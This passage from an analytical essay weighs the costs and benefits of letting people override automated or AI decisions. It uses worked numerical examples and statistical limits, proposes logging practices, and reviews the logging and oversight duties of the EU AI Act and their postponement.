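The evidence tends to be best where a single mistake does the least harm. If someone pooled all eight records, low-stakes, well-measured overrides would make up nearly all of the total, and the average would be a poor guide to the few with the most at stake. Different fields also need different corrections. A reader has reason to discount the rescues claimed in nuclear history, but to assume that airline crews prevent more accidents than the files show.

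### The total

The value of letting people override a machine is the benefit of their overrides minus the cost of keeping that power:

V = Σ b_i − (staff + delay + alerts + false confidence).

The sum covers every override, recorded or not, and all the terms use the same unit. V is positive if people and the machine together do better than the machine would alone.

Checking takes staff time and causes delay even when people accept the machine's output. If each check adds a loss of 0.001 units, checking a million outputs adds 1,000 units before anyone has overridden anything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. A fair account must also include each loss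 only once. If an override delays a patient's treatment, that delay is already part of b_i, and only the general staff time and delay from checking belong in the second term.

False confidence is the easiest drawback of human oversight to overlook. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

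An invented example shows how this can cause a net loss despite many rescues. Without human checks, a company would buy a machine that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 uses. Because it expects its staff to catch 95% of errors, it buys a cheaper machine that makes ten times as many. In 100,000 uses, the cheaper machine makes 100 errors. The staff catch only 50, which the log records as rescues, and the other 50 cause accidents. The better machine would have caused 10 accidents. If each accident counts as a loss of one unit, the sum of b_i is 50 and the cost of false confidence is 90, so V is −40, leaving aside the difference in price.

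Missed overrides do not count toward V, because the machine's choice would have stood in those cases even if nobody had been allowed to override it. A fair account should report them alongside V to show how well people use the power to override. Let R be the benefit of all rescues, H the harm of all harmful overrides and M the benefit that people missed by accepting bad output. The overrides produced R − H, while perfect use would have produced R + M. If R is 200, H is 50 and M is 350, people achieved 150 out of a possible 550, or 27%. Such a low share is a reason to improve training or the display, but it is not a reason to abolish the power as long as V is positive.

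People can have information that the machine lacks and still make its decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the benefit of giving someone AI advice into the value of the information it adds and a penalty for using that information badly. The same division works for overrides. Suppose the machine alone loses an average of 10 units per case, the machine with a person overriding it loses 9, and the best possible use of their combined information would lose 7. The person's extra information is worth 3 units, but misuse loses 2, leaving an average benefit of 1. If misuse lost more than 3, overriding would do net harm.

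Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, a misuse of machine advice in which people treat the advice as independent of what they already know. For example, a doctor reads a blood test that triples the odds that a patient has a disease from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. An AI that relied on the same test then flags the patient. If the doctor counts the test a second time, her estimate rises to 50%, and she may accept a flag that she should have overridden.

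The sum of b_i also leaves out what an organisation learns from overrides. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers look at many cases and retrain or redesign the system. If one pilot's takeover leads the manufacturer to fix a fault across the fleet, the later benefits should count too, but only until someone would have found the fault anyway.

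### Why rare rescues dominate

Suppose that 10,000 routine overrides lose 0.1 units each, or 1,000 in all, and that one further override may have averted a loss of 100,000. If p is the chance that it did, the expected total, before the cost of keeping the power, is

100,000 × p − 1,000.

The total is zero when p is 1%, +4,000 when p is 5%, and −900 when p is 0.1%. If keeping the power subtracts another 1,000 units, the break-even value of p rises to 2%.

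An error of one percentage point in p therefore changes the total by as much as all 10,000 routine overrides together. A reviewer could measure all of those overrides perfectly and still not know whether the total is positive. The estimates for Petrov's decision ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 15%, which in this example would put the total between −995 and +14,000.

Comparing organisations would not help much. If 100 of them had this record and p was 1% for each, about 99 would have lost 1,000 units and one would have gained 99,000. Their logs would look alike, because each would contain 10,000 small losses and one frightening incident that ended well.

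Many organisations have no rescue on file, but this is weaker evidence against rescues than it seems. If a fraction r of overrides are rescues, the chance of finding none among 10,000 is (1 − r)^10,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only higher rates. This is an example of the statistical rule of three, by which the rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without an event. At that upper limit, 10,000 overrides would include three rescues on average, which would outweigh the routine loss of 1,000 units if each was worth more than about 333 units.

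If a rescue is worth 100,000 units, one rescue per million overrides is enough to break even. An organisation would need about three million overrides without a rescue to rule out that rate, and few will ever have that many.

The rule of three also assumes that the overrides are similar and independent, and that reviewers would recognise any rescue. Reviewers often miss rescues, because an averted disaster can look exactly like a false alarm. If they recognise only one rescue in ten, the upper limit rises to 30 in 10,000, and a rescue needs to be worth only about 33 units to offset the routine loss.

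### Catastrophic mistakes need the same weight

This reasoning seems able to justify any power to override. However badly routine overrides turn out, a supporter can always name a bigger disaster that the next one might avert, and no realistic record will refute the claim.

Overrides can also cause disasters. A record of 10,000 overrides with no catastrophic harm is still compatible with overrides causing catastrophes at a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If a catastrophe counts as 100,000 units of harm, whether an override averts it or causes it, the upper limits on the two rates put the expected total net benefit anywhere from about −301,000 to +299,000. A critic could use the lower figure to argue for banning overrides as easily as a supporter could use the higher one to defend them.

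Let r be the rate of catastrophic rescues and h the rate of catastrophic harmful overrides. Overriding then breaks even when

(r − h) × 100,000 = 0.1,

which means that such rescues must be more common than such harms by one in a million overrides. Counting past overrides will hardly ever reveal so small a difference, so both sides have to argue from how the system works.

A fair account includes whether anyone can correct a mistaken override in time, as the Soviet radars would probably have allowed in 1983. The possible harm is also limited if people can only stop a machine and stopping it is safe. According to the European Commission's text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, be able to halt the system "in a safe state". A factory robot usually has such a state, but an airliner in flight does not, so pressing a stop button on an airliner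 could be fatal.

Cheaper safeguards weaken the argument further. If a second sensor would expose nine in ten of the false alarms that an officer would reject, the officer's power to override is worth only a tenth as much once the sensor is installed. In the example above, the break-even chance would rise from 1% to 10%. A supporter therefore has to show that the disaster is plausible, that the override would avert it and that nothing else would.

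### Records that would make overrides easier to judge

Six steps would greatly reduce the guesswork about routine overrides.

| Step | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the machine's output before the human acts | Nobody has to reconstruct the machine's choice from memory | Storage, and a risk to privacy |
| Log the human's reasons and confidence | Reviewers can tell private information from habit | Staff time, and some meaningless answers |
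| Review a random sample of accepted outputs | Missed overrides come to light | Expert time, mostly spent on correct outputs |
| Randomise where the stakes allow | Supplies missing outcomes for groups of cases | Some cases get the option that turns out worse |
| Hide the outcome from reviewers | Reduces hindsight bias and outcome bias | Work to prepare files, and the loss of some real clues |
| Report ranges | Readers can see how much depends on guesses | The answer may remain open |

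The log of the machine's output should include the software version, since a record of overriding last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. It should also show when the person saw the output and how long they had to respond. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a bare list of actions, times and permissions cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene, because the record must show that someone had the authority to act and enough time to use it. Janssen also argues that a record must both classify events and show how they are related. For an override, the record must link the human's action to the particular output it replaced. This link is missing from the hospital logs that count an override even when the doctor cancels the drug an hour later. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different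 amounts of detail, but has not reported results.

Confidence ratings are useful because people give them before they know the outcome. If staff say they are 90% sure that the machine is wrong in each of 200 overrides, it should have been wrong in about 180. If it was wrong in only 120, they are overconfident. At 30 seconds each, recording reasons and confidence for 10,000 overrides would take about 83 hours, so an organisation might ask for them in a random tenth of overrides. In some cases, it could also ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. This takes longer, but it shows what they would have done without the machine and whether they are counting the same evidence twice.

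The sample of accepted outputs has to be random. Some participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find mistakes. Suppose reviewers check a random 1,000 of 100,000 accepted outputs and find five that someone should have overridden. Each of these stands for 100, so the estimate is 500 missed overrides, with a 95% range of roughly 160 to 1,200. Reviewers could check a larger share of the outputs that seem risky if they gave each missed override found there a proportionally smaller weight. The same correction works for recorded overrides. If reviewers know the chance that an override enters the record, they can divide its b_i by that chance to correct the total for the missing ones. This cannot account for a kind of override that never enters the record.

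A court can randomly withhold the score in some cases, as Dane County did, and a retailer can randomly ignore some of its merchants' overrides. Either approach needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 10% to 9%, an organisation needs about 14,000 cases in each group. To have the same chance of detecting that overrides halve a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, it needs about 480,000 in each. Randomisation therefore suits frequent decisions with modest stakes, and even there someone should be ready to stop the experiment early, as the review board did in the warfarin trial.

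Reviewers should get case files that end at the moment of decision, including both cases that ended well and cases that ended badly. If possible, the files should hide whether the person overrode the machine, so that reviewers first say what they would have done. Because the outcome can be legitimate evidence, reviewers can give one verdict before learning it and a second afterwards, and the organisation can keep both. Hiding the outcome does not work for incidents so famous that every reviewer already knows how they ended.

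The limits on b_i give a range for the total value of a set of overrides. Take 100 overrides where losses run from 0 to 1. Reviewers can fully score 50 of them, for a total of +12. Another 45 ended well, but nobody knows how the machine's choice would have ended, so together they add between 0 and 45. The last five ended in the full loss and add between −5 and 0. The overrides are therefore worth between 7 and 57 units, or between −13 and +37 after subtracting 20 units of costs. If a simulation then shows that the machine's choice could have ended badly in at most 10 of the 45, the range after costs narrows to between −13 and +2. On this record, the power to override looks hard to justify. Reporting only the midpoint of the earlier range after costs, +12, would have concealed this.

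### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of these records, though fewer than its emphasis on human oversight might suggest. Under the logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use.

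The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. These logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, any input that led to a match and who verified the result. An auditor could learn who checked a match, but not necessarily whether they rejected it. The minimum also omits input from searches that found no match, so it would not help an auditor find faces the system missed.

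Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system and to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. It does not require anyone to record an override. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log and providing oversight are separate duties.

Two further articles deal with storage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers providers, the companies that supply the systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use them. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short to learn how a bail decision turned out, and is far too short to study rare rescues.

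Article 26 also requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately. An override that prevents an incident does not trigger this duty, but if the override gives the deployer reason to think the system is dangerous, the deployer must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system until further notice. The official files should therefore include some dramatic rescues along with the accidents, but few routine overrides of either kind.

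Lawyers and engineers disagree about how much more the logging rule implies. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when someone checks the output and who makes the final decision. Janssen thinks Article 12 requires less and relies instead on Article 14, arguing that an organisation has no evidence of effective oversight if its records cannot show that a person could have intervened. Janssen's reading seems closer to the text. The legislators required logs to name the people involved in biometric identification, which suggests that they chose not to require this elsewhere.

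Advice for companies sometimes goes further than the law. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that to prove oversight, small firms need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, not just an organisational chart. Under a voluntary standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, logs should show who approved an important action, when, and what they decided. Either would improve on a bare log, but a firm that recorded only abnormal behaviour would still miss the cases where a person wrongly rejected a normal output.

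The Act comes closest to requiring the first of the six steps, because a log without the machine's output would rarely be much use for monitoring. None of these articles requires deployers to record reasons or confidence, sample accepted outputs, randomise, hide outcomes from reviewers or report ranges. A deployer could do most of this as part of its duty to monitor the system.

As of early December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the four articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it did not change their wording. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. The Act mostly does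 not apply directly to aviation, but the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. New units of the same model are exempt too. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so an agency that buys a risk score in 2027 might not have to meet the logging rules for almost three years.

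The standards that will specify what to log are also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, went out for comment in May. It has headings for events that help deployers monitor a system and for the people who review biometric matches, but none for overrides. Smith reported in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but that standard covers quality management.

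The Commission must also publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could ask providers to collect a random sample of accepted outputs along with the overrides, which would give regulators their first regular estimate of missed overrides.
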